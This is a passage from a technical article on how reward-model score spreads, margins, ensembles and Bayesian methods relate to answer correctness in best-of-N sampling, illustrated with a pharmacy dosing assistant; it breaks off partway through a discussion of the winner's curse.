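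The same symmetry holds in actual samples. *VCRL* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the sample variance for k correct answers out of N as k(N − k) / (N(N − 1)), so one correct answer out of eight and seven out of eight both give a standard deviation of 0.35. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance that all N answers receive the same mark, which makes the spread zero, as p^N + (1 − p)^N. For eight answers, that chance is 66% at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.95.

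The symmetry is useful for training. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) calls p(1 − p) a question's "learnability", because under common training methods a model learns nothing from a question whose answers all get the same mark. Jiang and colleagues used the variance to choose training questions. After the first 20 training steps, they kept new questions only if the model had answered correctly in 5 to 11 of 16 attempts. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.8 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.1 for the best of three other methods. A training system can skip questions that are too easy or too hard, but a pharmacy should release answers to the easy ones and abstain on the hard ones.

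An imperfect verifier can make a question that the language model always gets right look more uncertain than one it always gets wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a verifier that rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. If such a verifier rejects 20% of correct answers, its scores on the first question have a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.40. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers, the standard deviation on the second is only 0.22. A verifier that accepts half of all answers regardless of correctness gives every question the maximum standard deviation of 0.5, and its scores provide no information about correctness.

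A developer therefore has to interpret the spread together with the level of the scores. With a perfect verifier, mean scores of 0.05 and 0.95 distinguish the two questions. With a preference-trained reward model, the mean is a rougher guide because the offset varies from prompt to prompt. During testing, the developer can get a reference point by scoring a pharmacist's answer to the same prompt. If that answer scores 2.3, the model's answers to prompt A are probably about as good, but if it scores 6, they may all be poor.

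### Wide spreads do not indicate an accurate reward model

Razin and colleagues study how the variance of reward scores affects policy-gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts a language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If all the likely answers have nearly equal scores, small adjustments barely change the average score, and training is slow. Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a fixed amount. This time is proportional to 1 / V^(1/3), where V is the average variance over the training prompts, so reducing V by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer.

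That limit does not apply to best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are. Their finding that variance and accuracy are separate properties still applies, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distances between them.

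In one experiment, Razin and colleagues treated the scores of an existing reward model as the truth and multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the prompts. The altered model still ranked every pair correctly, but its average variance was 0.111. Five reward models trained on preferences had variances between 0.314 and 0.630, yet they ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. The researchers also compared four public reward models on the answers of six language models. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy and the highest variance on all six, so a developer who picks the reward model with the widest spreads could end up with the least accurate one.

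Razin and colleagues also measured how the variance changes with the language model that generates the answers. The reward model GRM-Gemma-2-2B had a variance of 0.500 on answers from a version of Llama-3.2-1B that they had fine-tuned, and 0.261 on answers from the ready-made instruction-tuned version. Its accuracy was almost the same on both, at 72% and 73%. The researchers had first divided the scores by their overall standard deviation for each language model, so each variance is roughly the share of the total variation in scores that lies between answers to the same prompt. That share can fall because scores for the same prompt become more alike or because scores differ more from prompt to prompt, so a lower variance after a change of language model is not evidence that the new model is more certain of its answers.

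## What score differences have been shown to predict

Developers would like score differences to predict which of two answers is better, whether drawing more answers will help, and whether the returned answer is correct. Experiments support the first use well and the second moderately. The evidence for the third, which matters most to the pharmacy, is indirect.

### Which of two answers is better

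If a reward model scores one answer far above another, it should be right about the pair more often than if the scores are close. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, tested this with a reward model that learned from users' reactions instead of preference pairs. A language model read what users wrote after receiving an answer and sorted the reactions into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers then dropped the neutral level. The reward model learned from the remaining 186,000 cases to predict which of the other four levels applied, so its scores run from 1 to 4. A difference between two of these scores has no ready-made meaning as a probability. The researchers therefore used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to pairs with known outcomes:

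confidence = sigmoid(a × score difference + b)

They fitted a and b on half of the pairs from one part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, and measured calibration on the other half. The expected calibration error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for an older reward model, ArmoRM. Since both halves came from the same benchmark, the result does not show whether the calibration would hold on different questions.

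The reward model was more accurate when the two answers' scores were further apart. It picked the better answer 87% of the time when the scores differed by more than 0.2, as they did in roughly half of the pairs. Its accuracy on all pairs was 77% or 78%, depending on the model's size, so it must have been right on only about 67% to 70% of the pairs with closer scores.

Language models that act as judges provide another kind of margin. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, had a judge read a question with two answers, A and B, and reply with one letter. Their confidence score is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two letters:

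c = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

For a Bradley–Terry reward model, P(A) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), and the expression reduces to |r_A − r_B|. The two margins are therefore on the same scale, although a judge reads both answers together and a reward model scores them separately. Accuracy generally rose with the margin in six base models from different developers, on three training sets and two benchmarks. For their own trained judge, Zhu and colleagues compared error rates above and below a margin of 5:

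| Benchmark | Share of pairs above 5 | Errors above 5 | Errors below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% |

The margin separates easy pairs from hard ones on all three benchmarks. A margin of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1, so if the judge's probabilities were calibrated, fewer than 0.7% of its choices with margins above 5 would be wrong. But the actual error rate was more than four times that on RewardBench and more than thirty times that on JudgeBench, where the better answer is the objectively correct one. In one of the mistakes, a user asked how best to destroy an old building on their own property, and the judge preferred a refusal to a sensible demolition guide by a margin of 5.62.

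The same margin therefore corresponds to very different error rates on different material. A developer who fits a and b on RewardBench pairs and then applies them to pairs like those in JudgeBench would greatly underestimate the error rate.

In these benchmarks, one answer in every pair is also better than the other, which may not be true of the top two of N answers. For example, Prompt B's two highest-scoring answers could name the same dose, or both could be wrong.

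### Whether more answers will help

Another answer improves a best-of-N result only if it scores higher than the current best. The chance of that depends on how the scores are distributed, so the spread is directly relevant here. Raman and colleagues use it to divide a fixed number of draws among several prompts:

1. Draw the same number of answers to each prompt and score them.
2. Estimate each prompt's score distribution by placing a small bell curve around every observed score and averaging the curves. The curves are wider if the scores have a larger standard deviation.
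3. Simulate further draws from each estimated distribution to find how much they would raise the prompt's best score on average.
4. Assign the remaining draws one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest expected gain.

The last step is called greedy because it allocates one draw at a time without considering later ones. If the estimates are exact, planning further ahead would not improve the allocation, because each extra draw for a prompt adds no more than the one before it. Once the system has fixed the allocation, it can draw all the remaining answers in parallel.

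From the pharmacy's eight scores per prompt, this method predicts that a ninth answer would raise the best score by about 0.15 for prompt B and by 0.006 for prompt A, so nearly all the extra draws would go to B.

Raman and colleagues tested the method on 12 pairs, combining four language models with three reward models. For each pair, they ran 50 batches of five prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with an average of 120 draws per prompt, 90 of them in the first step. They compared the sum of the five best scores with the sum under equal division of the draws, repeating each comparison 100 times. Depending on the pair, the method won more often than it lost on 76% to 100% of the batches. The advantage was usually small, with median win rates between 0.54 and 0.62, where 0.5 would mean no advantage. The method also kept up with equal division when equal division had about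 20% more draws.

A small advantage is unsurprising after 90 draws, because going from 90 to 120 raises the expected best score by only about 0.1 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. The method did better with larger batches, which give it more prompts to choose between. Compared with other pairings of the same language model, it did worst where most score distributions had a long tail of low scores, which widens the spread without making a new best score more likely.

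Raman and colleagues also give an example in which two prompts with the same spread benefit differently from more draws. The model succeeds 95% of the time on one prompt and 5% on the other. With a perfect verifier, both prompts' scores have the same standard deviation, but after a few draws usually only the second prompt can still benefit from more. If each prompt gets 25 draws, the expected number of prompts solved is 1.72. If each gets ten and the remaining 30 go to whichever prompt is still unsolved, the expected number rises to 1.87. The choice of where to use more draws therefore depends on the best score so far as well as on the spread.

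In these experiments, success means a higher reward score. If prompt B's scores spread widely because the reward model scores some wordings higher than others, extra draws will yield an answer whose wording scores even higher, but the dose may be no more accurate.

Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, measured correctness in two of their three experiments. Their system predicts the benefit of more draws from the prompt alone, before the language model has written anything. A small add-on reads the model's internal representation of the prompt and estimates λ, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The b-th attempt then adds the following amount to the chance of at least one success:

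gain = λ(1 − λ)^(b − 1)

On mathematics problems, the method performed as well as equal division while using 25% to 50% fewer draws, when the average budget was at least eight draws. The experiment used a checker that had access to the right answers, so a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. A real reward model would miss some correct answers, so the saving could be smaller in practice.

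On programming problems, where unit tests served as the checker, the language model never solved about half of the tasks, and small errors in λ led to wasted attempts. For example, if the add-on predicts λ = 0.01 for an impossible task, the eighth attempt has an apparent gain of 0.0093. This is over nine times the gain of an eighth attempt at a task with λ = 0.6, so the system wastes attempts on the impossible task. At high budgets, the version that optimised each batch directly did worse than dividing attempts equally among tasks. Grouping tasks with similar predictions and giving the tasks in each group the same budget avoided the problem.

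The third experiment used chat prompts and a reward model's scores. The saving was only 0% to 10% on the full test set. It rose to 25% to 40% when Damani and colleagues kept only the tenth of prompts with the lowest variance in reward scores and the tenth with the highest. This supports the idea that prompts with wide and narrow spreads need different numbers of draws. But the researchers chose the extremes on purpose, and they again measured the outcome by reward score.

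Some statistics predict the benefit of best-of-N for a whole system rather than for a single question. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compared 56 configurations, each a combination of a language model, a fine-tuning method and a domain (mathematics or programming). The study drew 64 answers to each of 200 questions at three temperatures and defined the gain as the accuracy of best-of-N minus the average accuracy of a single answer. Its predictor ranked held-out configurations by gain with a correlation of 0.90.

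The predictor behind that figure does not use the score spread, so the figure is not evidence for the spread. Its four inputs are how much answer agreement varies between questions, the median entropy of the answers (a measure of how evenly they divide among different results), the variation in length, and how early the first correct answer appears, which requires questions with known answers. On 50 of the configurations, mean answer entropy alone did about as well as all four inputs together (0.889 against 0.890), while the average reward score reached only 0.57. An earlier version with 18 inputs, trained only on mathematics, had a correlation of −0.56 on programming, so it tended to rank the configurations in reverse order.

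Best-of-N can produce a large gain in accuracy and still return unreliable answers. If it raises accuracy from 20% to 50%, the gain is 30 percentage points, but half of the answers are still wrong.

### Whether the returned answer is correct

None of the experiments described so far directly tested whether the score spread predicts correctness. To do so, a developer could sample N answers to each of many questions with known answers, then record the standard deviation of the reward scores and whether the top-scoring answer was correct. The AUROC would measure how well the spread separates correct top-scoring answers from wrong ones. Somebody may have published such a test, but until a developer has seen one for a similar system, or run one, the claim that a narrow spread means a correct answer is a hypothesis.

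The opposite may even be true in some systems. With a perfect verifier, any difference among the N scores means that at least one answer is correct, and the system returns a correct one. If the scores are all the same, the answers are either all correct or all wrong.

Suppose that N = 8, and that each sampled answer has a 95% chance of being correct for half of the questions and a 5% chance for the other half. About 66% of the questions in each half then have a spread of zero. Half of the answers returned for these questions are wrong, while every question with a wider spread gets a correct answer. Treating a narrow spread as a sign of confidence would give an AUROC of about 0.25, much worse than chance.

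The usual reading, that a narrow spread is the safer sign, works better if the model rarely gets all its answers wrong and the reward model often picks badly. When all eight answers are right, even a bad reward model will pick a right one, but when only some are right, it may pick a wrong one. Whether a narrow or a wide spread is safer therefore depends on the difficulty of the questions and the quality of the reward model, and a developer has to measure which is the case.

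The nearest evidence concerns the margin between two answers' scores and the level of individual scores. The margins in *WildReward* and *CAMEL* predict which of two answers is better. Peng and colleagues also tested score levels, using 948 real conversations to check whether answers that users accepted scored higher than rejected answers to other prompts. Their reward model separated accepted from rejected answers clearly better than several conventional models trained on preference pairs, which is expected if training on pairs leaves score levels undetermined. But users can be satisfied with a wrong answer. Terven and colleagues' verifier did predict correctness, but it used the score of a single answer, not the spread of scores across answers.

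Once the system has saved the scores, the developer can test whether their spread predicts correctness with little extra work. The test should compare the spread with the top score, the mean score and answer agreement on the same questions, because a spread that predicts correctness may add no information beyond these simpler signals.

### Answer agreement and semantic entropy

Researchers have tested answer agreement against correctness many times. Its best-known refinement is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024. The method samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning. It adds up the probabilities that the language model gave to the answers in each group, scaled so that all groups sum to 1, and computes:

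H = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

Suppose the eight answers to prompt B are equally probable, and three name the same dose while the other five each name a different one. One group then has a probability of 3/8 and the other five have 1/8 each, so the entropy H is 1.67. Eight different doses would give 2.08, the maximum for eight answers. If all eight answers agree, the single group has a probability of 1, and H is 0 because log 1 = 0.

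Semantic entropy is zero for every question on which the answers agree, whether they are right or wrong, so it cannot rank these questions, and its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that in some datasets, the unanimous answer was wrong for nearly half of such questions. Across all questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.77 for two language models on a Chinese and an English set of factual questions.

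Ma and colleagues' alternative uses logits, the raw scores behind the language model's word probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities, so logits of 20 and 18 give the same result as 5 and 3. But the overall level can still be informative, because logits tend to be higher on subjects that the model saw often in training. The method averages the logits of the words that the model chose and combines the results for all answers with the same meaning. On questions where all the answers agreed, this raised the AUROC from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to between 0.59 and 0.67, which is still far too low for deciding on a dose.

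The score spread also tends to miss errors that all the samples share, because answers that agree and are worded similarly usually get similar scores whether they are right or wrong.

### Word probabilities and stated confidence

A language model's probabilities for its own words are available from a single answer. The simplest signal is their product, which is the probability of the whole answer. Kang and colleagues' self-certainty instead measures how far the probabilities of all possible next words are from being equal at each step. These signals can reflect choices of wording as well as facts. A model may give "take" and "use" similar probabilities while giving one dose a high probability, and it may also give a wrong dose a high probability.

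*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty measures on four tasks and three language models. The measures used word probabilities, variation between samples, internal states and the model's assessment of its own answers. Their association with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. A measure that ranked high on one task or model could rank much lower on another. The models were small and dated, two of them from the Llama 2 family, so the exact rankings may not apply to current systems.

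Some of the variation comes from how the tasks define an error. One task supplies a document and counts any statement that the document does not support as a hallucination, even if the statement is true and the model gives it with high confidence. If the pharmacy's assistant has to answer from the hospital's own guidelines, a confident answer from general medical knowledge could be an error of this kind.

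Developers can also ask the model how sure it is. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested this for two model families on 100 trivia questions, having each model state its confidence as a number with its answer. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. Agreement with three additional answers reached only 0.765 and 0.790, and adding it to the stated confidence did not reliably improve the result. In six of the two models' 17 errors, all three additional answers agreed with the wrong answer.

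The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few errors. The stated confidence also depended on how the request was phrased. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again with equivalent prompts, the stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. With a cut-off of 0.8, these changes would have reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Tested on |
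|---|---|---|
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.77 and 0.79 | 100 trivia questions, two models (Meyer and colleagues) |
| Stated confidence | 0.96 and 0.94 | The same questions and models |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 to 0.77 | Two sets of factual questions, two models (Ma and colleagues) |
| Semantic energy | 0.75 to 0.81 | The same questions and models |

The two studies used different models and mostly different questions, so only comparisons within each study are fair. Stated confidence can also be useless. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten small open-weight models to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with true accuracy.

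### Trained confidence can turn into a measure of consistency

Yax and colleagues then trained the same ten models to predict their own accuracy, defined for each question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. The training questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from other topics. After training, the correlation between predicted and true accuracy rose to an average of 0.73.

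To find out what the models had learned, the researchers compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, consistency. For a question with M options, it is:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. A model that puts 98% of its probability on a wrong option has high consistency and an accuracy of at most 2%.

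On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high estimates for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, although its true accuracy was lower on many questions. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

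Distance from the training questions explains much of the difference. The arithmetic test questions were very similar to those in training, while the medical ones came from separate fields such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic answered questions from science and medicine, their confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The models had apparently learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question. This knowledge did not transfer to the new subjects, but consistency did because it is available for any question.

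Unlike these predictors, a reward model reads a finished answer, and nobody in this experiment trained one. But a verifier that shares its base model with the answering model, as Terven and colleagues' does, could have a similar weakness. On unfamiliar pharmacy questions, it might give high scores to whatever answer the language model gives consistently. Its scores and the agreement among answers would then look like independent reasons to trust an answer when they were the same reason. The developer can test for this by collecting questions that the language model consistently gets wrong and checking whether the verifier gives the wrong answers low scores.

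## Telling the reward model's own error from differences between answers

A reward model's scores alone cannot show how wrong it is, because each score combines the answer's quality with the model's error, and drawing more answers does not separate the two. Scoring the same answers with a second reward model adds information, because the answers' quality stays the same and any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the reward models.

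### A table of answers by reward models

Suppose that the pharmacy has three reward models score the same four answers, each naming a different dose. The scores are invented:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 10 mg | 1 | 6 | −1 | 2 |
| 20 mg | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 mg | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

Each model's scores are widely spread, with standard deviations of 2.2, 2.2 and 1.6, and each model has a clear top-scoring answer, but that answer differs between models. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, model 1's scores imply a 95% chance that a person would prefer 5 mg to 10 mg, and model 2's imply a 95% chance of the reverse. Model 3 scores 20 mg highest.

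With N answers and M reward models, the score of answer i from model j splits into four parts:

sᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here m is the average of the whole table, aᵢ is how far the answer's average lies from m, bⱼ is how far the model's average lies from m, and eᵢⱼ is the remainder. Model 2's score for 10 mg, for example, is 6 = 1 + 1 + 2 + 2. Squaring the parts and adding them up over the table gives:

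| Part | Sum of squares | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between answers (a) | 18 | 26% |
| Constant offsets between models (b) | 32 | 47% |
| Remainder (e) | 18 | 26% |

The offsets are the largest part, but they do not affect which answer wins. The remainder is as large as the differences between answers, and it is why the three models rank three different doses first.

Averaging the models' scores does not identify a single best dose, because 5 mg and 10 mg tie. The remainder has (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom, so its variance is about 18/6 = 3. If the models' errors are independent, each three-model average has a standard error of √(3/3) = 1, which is as large as the tied doses' lead over 20 mg. The pharmacy's assistant should therefore abstain, although any one of the three models alone would have given it a clear winner.

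The developer should put the reward models' scores on a common scale before making this split, or differences in scale will look like disagreement between the models.

### Ten reward models with one base

Banerjee and colleagues also report median variances across their ten reward models, on the same scale from 1 to 20, for four sets of prompts. The score difference is free of the constant offsets:

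| Prompts | Variance of the better answer's score | Variance of the score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

On safety prompts, the remaining variance of 0.85 means that the gap between two answers typically varied by about 0.9 points from model to model, so a gap of 0.2 between the top two answers would mean little. The mean variance was higher than the median on all four sets (1.56 against 0.85 on safety prompts), so the models disagreed much more on some prompts than on most.

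The near-zero figure for reasoning is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the ten "models" are ten final layers, called heads, on a single copy of the language model Gemma-2B-IT. The researchers trained one complete reward model, then added nine more heads and trained only the heads. Each head computes a weighted sum of the same 2,048 features, so if those features do not reflect an error in the reasoning, no head can detect it.

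### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of attaching an uncertainty to a reward score. The most common is an ensemble, which takes the mean of K scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty:

r = (1/K) Σ rₖ

u = √( Σ (rₖ − r)² / (K − 1) )

The members can be heads on a frozen language model, or LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the model's layers. Dropout, a variant that needs less compute, scores each answer several times, with a different random part of the model's features switched off each time. Offsets between members can inflate u, so *RewardUQ* adds a training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero. In the pharmacy's table, subtracting each model's average removes these offsets after training.

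A Bayesian reward model replaces the single best set of weights with a probability distribution over weights, given the training data. The exact distribution is too hard to compute. The Laplace approximation uses a bell curve centred on the trained weights, which is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the fit. For a head that computes a weighted sum of features z, the uncertainty of a score is:

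H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z )

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, w gives more weight to pairs whose answers have close scores, and λ keeps the reward model's weights from growing too large. The uncertainty is large if an answer has features that rarely differed within a training pair. To compare two answers, the developer can replace z with the difference between their features, which cancels any uncertainty common to both.

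In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied the Laplace approximation to a reward model's LoRA weights and subtracted a multiple of each score's standard deviation or variance from the score. They trained a small reward model on preferences generated by a much larger one, then drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. When they chose answers by the unpenalised scores, the larger model's scores for those answers eventually fell as N grew. Both penalties improved the results considerably.

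*RewardUQ* found that the size of the underlying model and its starting point mattered most, and that no method was best in every setting. The study's main score rises with correct choices between answers whose uncertainty intervals do not overlap, and falls with wrong ones. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but an ensemble of heads beat it after training on one of the three preference datasets. Both did much better when they started from a model already trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from a general-purpose language model, LoRA ensembles and dropout did better, because those methods adjust the whole model.

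A developer should therefore look for a good reward model to start from before worrying about the uncertainty method. But an ensemble built on one such model also inherits its mistakes.

### Confidence intervals on score differences

Best-of-N depends on differences between scores, so an interval on the difference is more useful than an interval on each score. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive one. Their model allows some annotators to be more reliable than others:

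P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid(σ(x) × (r₁ − r₂))

The factor σ(x) depends on facts about the annotator. A large value means that the annotator nearly always picks the better answer, zero means a coin toss, and a negative value means a tendency to pick the worse one. Given standard errors s₁ and s₂ for the two scores, the 95% interval for independent answers is:

(r₁ − r₂) ± 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

In the pharmacy's first example, the top two answers scored 2.1 and 1.9. With standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4, the interval for their difference runs from −0.78 to 1.18. It includes zero, so the scores do not establish which answer is better. For dependent answers, Liu and colleagues replace the square root with s₁ + s₂, which widens the interval to −1.17 to 1.57. The wider interval is the safer choice when the same reward model produces both scores, because both depend on the same estimated weights.

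In simulations, 95% intervals for the reward model's weights contained the true values 94.8% to 95.8% of the time. But the simulated rewards were weighted sums of known features, as the theory assumes. If a real reward model's features do not capture the dose, the interval can be narrow and still be wrong.

### Training a reward model to predict its own reliability

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a single process reward model, BetaPRM, to output two numbers for each step. The first, μ, is the estimated probability of reaching a correct answer from that step. The second, κ, expresses how precise the estimate is. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, with standard deviation:

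σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

At μ = 0.8, a κ of 3 gives a σ of 0.2, and a κ of 63 gives 0.05. The training labels come from 16 attempts to finish the solution from each step. An ordinary process reward model learns the share of successes as if it were exact, although 12 successes out of 16 could easily have been 10 or 14. BetaPRM instead learns to give a high probability to the observed count. An extra penalty discourages a high κ where μ is far from the observed share.

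Across four base models, BetaPRM raised best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over an ordinary process reward model. Li and colleagues also used σ to decide when to stop drawing answers. Their system stops when the leading answer's score minus its margin exceeds every other answer's score plus that answer's margin. The system used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than drawing 16 full answers, and accuracy rose slightly. When the researchers replaced BetaPRM with an ordinary process reward model, which has no learned κ, and used √(μ(1 − μ)) as the uncertainty, accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 22.4% and the system used more tokens.

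In an outside test, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that BetaPRM was less well calibrated than an ordinary process reward model, with an average expected calibration error of 0.286 against 0.257. Its best-of-16 accuracy was still slightly higher, at 55.7% against 55.0%. BetaPRM may therefore help to choose an answer, but its μ is not ready to be used as a probability of correctness.

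### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Reward models are less reliable on answers unlike those in their training data, and best-of-N with a large N is more likely to pick such answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, detect them with a second network, the predictor. They train it to reproduce the reward model's internal features T on ordinary answers from the language model. The predictor P does this well for familiar answers and badly for unusual ones, so its squared error can serve as a measure of uncertainty:

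α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

r_LCB(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × α(x, y)

The system returns the answer with the highest r_LCB. LCB stands for "lower confidence bound", but the bound has no stated probability, because α measures error in predicting features, not correctness. The developer has to choose the strength λ.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on that set and two harder ones. With 512 answers per question, accuracy was:

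| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, the system did better without the reward score. This is a serious failure of the reward model that the spread of its scores could not have revealed.

The penalty seems to work partly by detecting unusual formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer was long and lacked the required final line. An answer that gives a wrong dose in the usual format might well avoid the penalty, and a correct answer to an unusual question could receive a large one.

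### When reward models make the same mistake

The main objection to using several reward models is that their errors may not be independent. Models trained on the same preferences, or built on the same base, can all overrate the same wrong answer. Their scores then agree, so the remainder in the table is small.

Suppose that each model's error has variance 1 after the offsets are removed, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average of M models then has an error variance of:

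ρ + (1 − ρ)/M

If the errors of ten reward models each have variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, the variance of their mean is 0.55, so its standard error is 0.74. The disagreement between the models reflects only the part of the error that they do not share, which has variance 0.5. A developer who assumed independence would therefore calculate a standard error of √(0.5/10) = 0.22, less than a third of the true value. Adding models makes the underestimate worse, because the calculated error shrinks towards zero while the true one never falls below 0.71.

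Qiao and colleagues describe a source of shared error in process reward models. The labels usually come from a strong language model, while the system in use may rely on a weaker one. If the strong model succeeds from a certain step 80% of the time and the weak one 50%, ten perfectly trained reward models will all output 0.8, which is 0.3 too high for the weak model. Their remedy uses a separate network to estimate which ensemble members are most reliable, then gives more weight to the members with the lowest scores. It cut the average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186. However, a weighted average cannot fall below the lowest member's score, so the remedy would not help when every member outputs 0.8.

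Earlier studies, as Yang and colleagues summarise them, found mixed results for ensembles of reward models. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles substantially reduce the harm from selecting on flawed scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that selection can still exploit all the members' errors at once, even when the members were pretrained separately. Zhang and colleagues found that ensembles of heads brought only limited gains in best-of-N, while LoRA ensembles did about as well as ensembles of complete models.

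The best evidence that disagreement between closely related reward models can be useful comes from Banerjee and colleagues. They fine-tuned a language model with rewards from an ensemble of 20 heads on one base, giving less weight to scores on which the heads disagreed. The model ended up worse than it started in 5% to 7% of runs, compared with 28% to 64% under ordinary training, depending on how far training moved it. Each percentage is based on only about 20 runs. Another reward model judged the results, and it was trained on human preferences from the same collection as the ensemble, so a mistake that both had learned from those preferences would have counted as a success.

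A developer can measure how often two reward models share errors by testing them on pairs of answers where a pharmacist has marked the better one. If each model chooses the wrong answer on 20% of pairs, both would be wrong on about 4% if their errors were independent. If both were wrong on 15%, the second model would add little protection. Reward models with different base models and training data are less likely to share errors, but a developer can confirm this only by testing them.

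### The cost of M times N scorings

Scoring eight answers with ten separate reward models takes 80 scorings per question. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that ten complete models need about 90 GB of storage, while one model with ten heads needs 9.34 GB. Training the ten heads took 7 hours, compared with 51 hours for the first complete model. One pass through the shared base produces all ten scores for an answer, so the extra heads add little computation, but they are also the most likely to share mistakes.

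Using very few reward models is also risky. In a simulation by Banerjee and colleagues, training updates that ignored uncertainty made the model worse 3.4% of the time. Weighting the rewards by variances estimated from three reward models raised this to 5.2%, because the estimates were noisy. The rate was 2.3% with five reward models and 1.0% with twenty. The simulation used errors that were independent between reward models, so real ensembles may need more members or may never do as well.

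The pharmacy could save money by scoring all eight answers with one model and only the top two with the other nine, which takes 26 scorings instead of 80. This would show whether the models rank those two answers differently, but it would miss a correct answer that the first model ranked third or lower.

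## Why the top-scoring answer is less reliable than its score suggests

An answer can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model scored it too high. The answer that best-of-N returns is therefore more likely than the others to have an inflated score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

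Suppose eight answers to a dosing question are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the eight errors averages 1.42, and the assistant always returns the answer with that error. With 64 answers, the largest error averages 2.34. If the answers also differ in quality, again with a standard deviation of 1, about half of the top-scoring answer's lead over the average score comes from higher quality and half from error.

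### How a calibrated score becomes overconfident

Calibrating the scores on single answers removes only part of this bias. A very high score tends to contain a positive error whether or not the system selects the answer, and calibration corrects for that error on average. But the average covers both easy and hard questions, and selection changes the proportion of each.

Suppose that half of the pharmacy's questions are easy and half are hard, and that its verifier gives every answer a score of either 0.85 or 0.14:

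| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that score 0.85 | 80% | 20% |
| Share of these that are correct | 95% | 45% |
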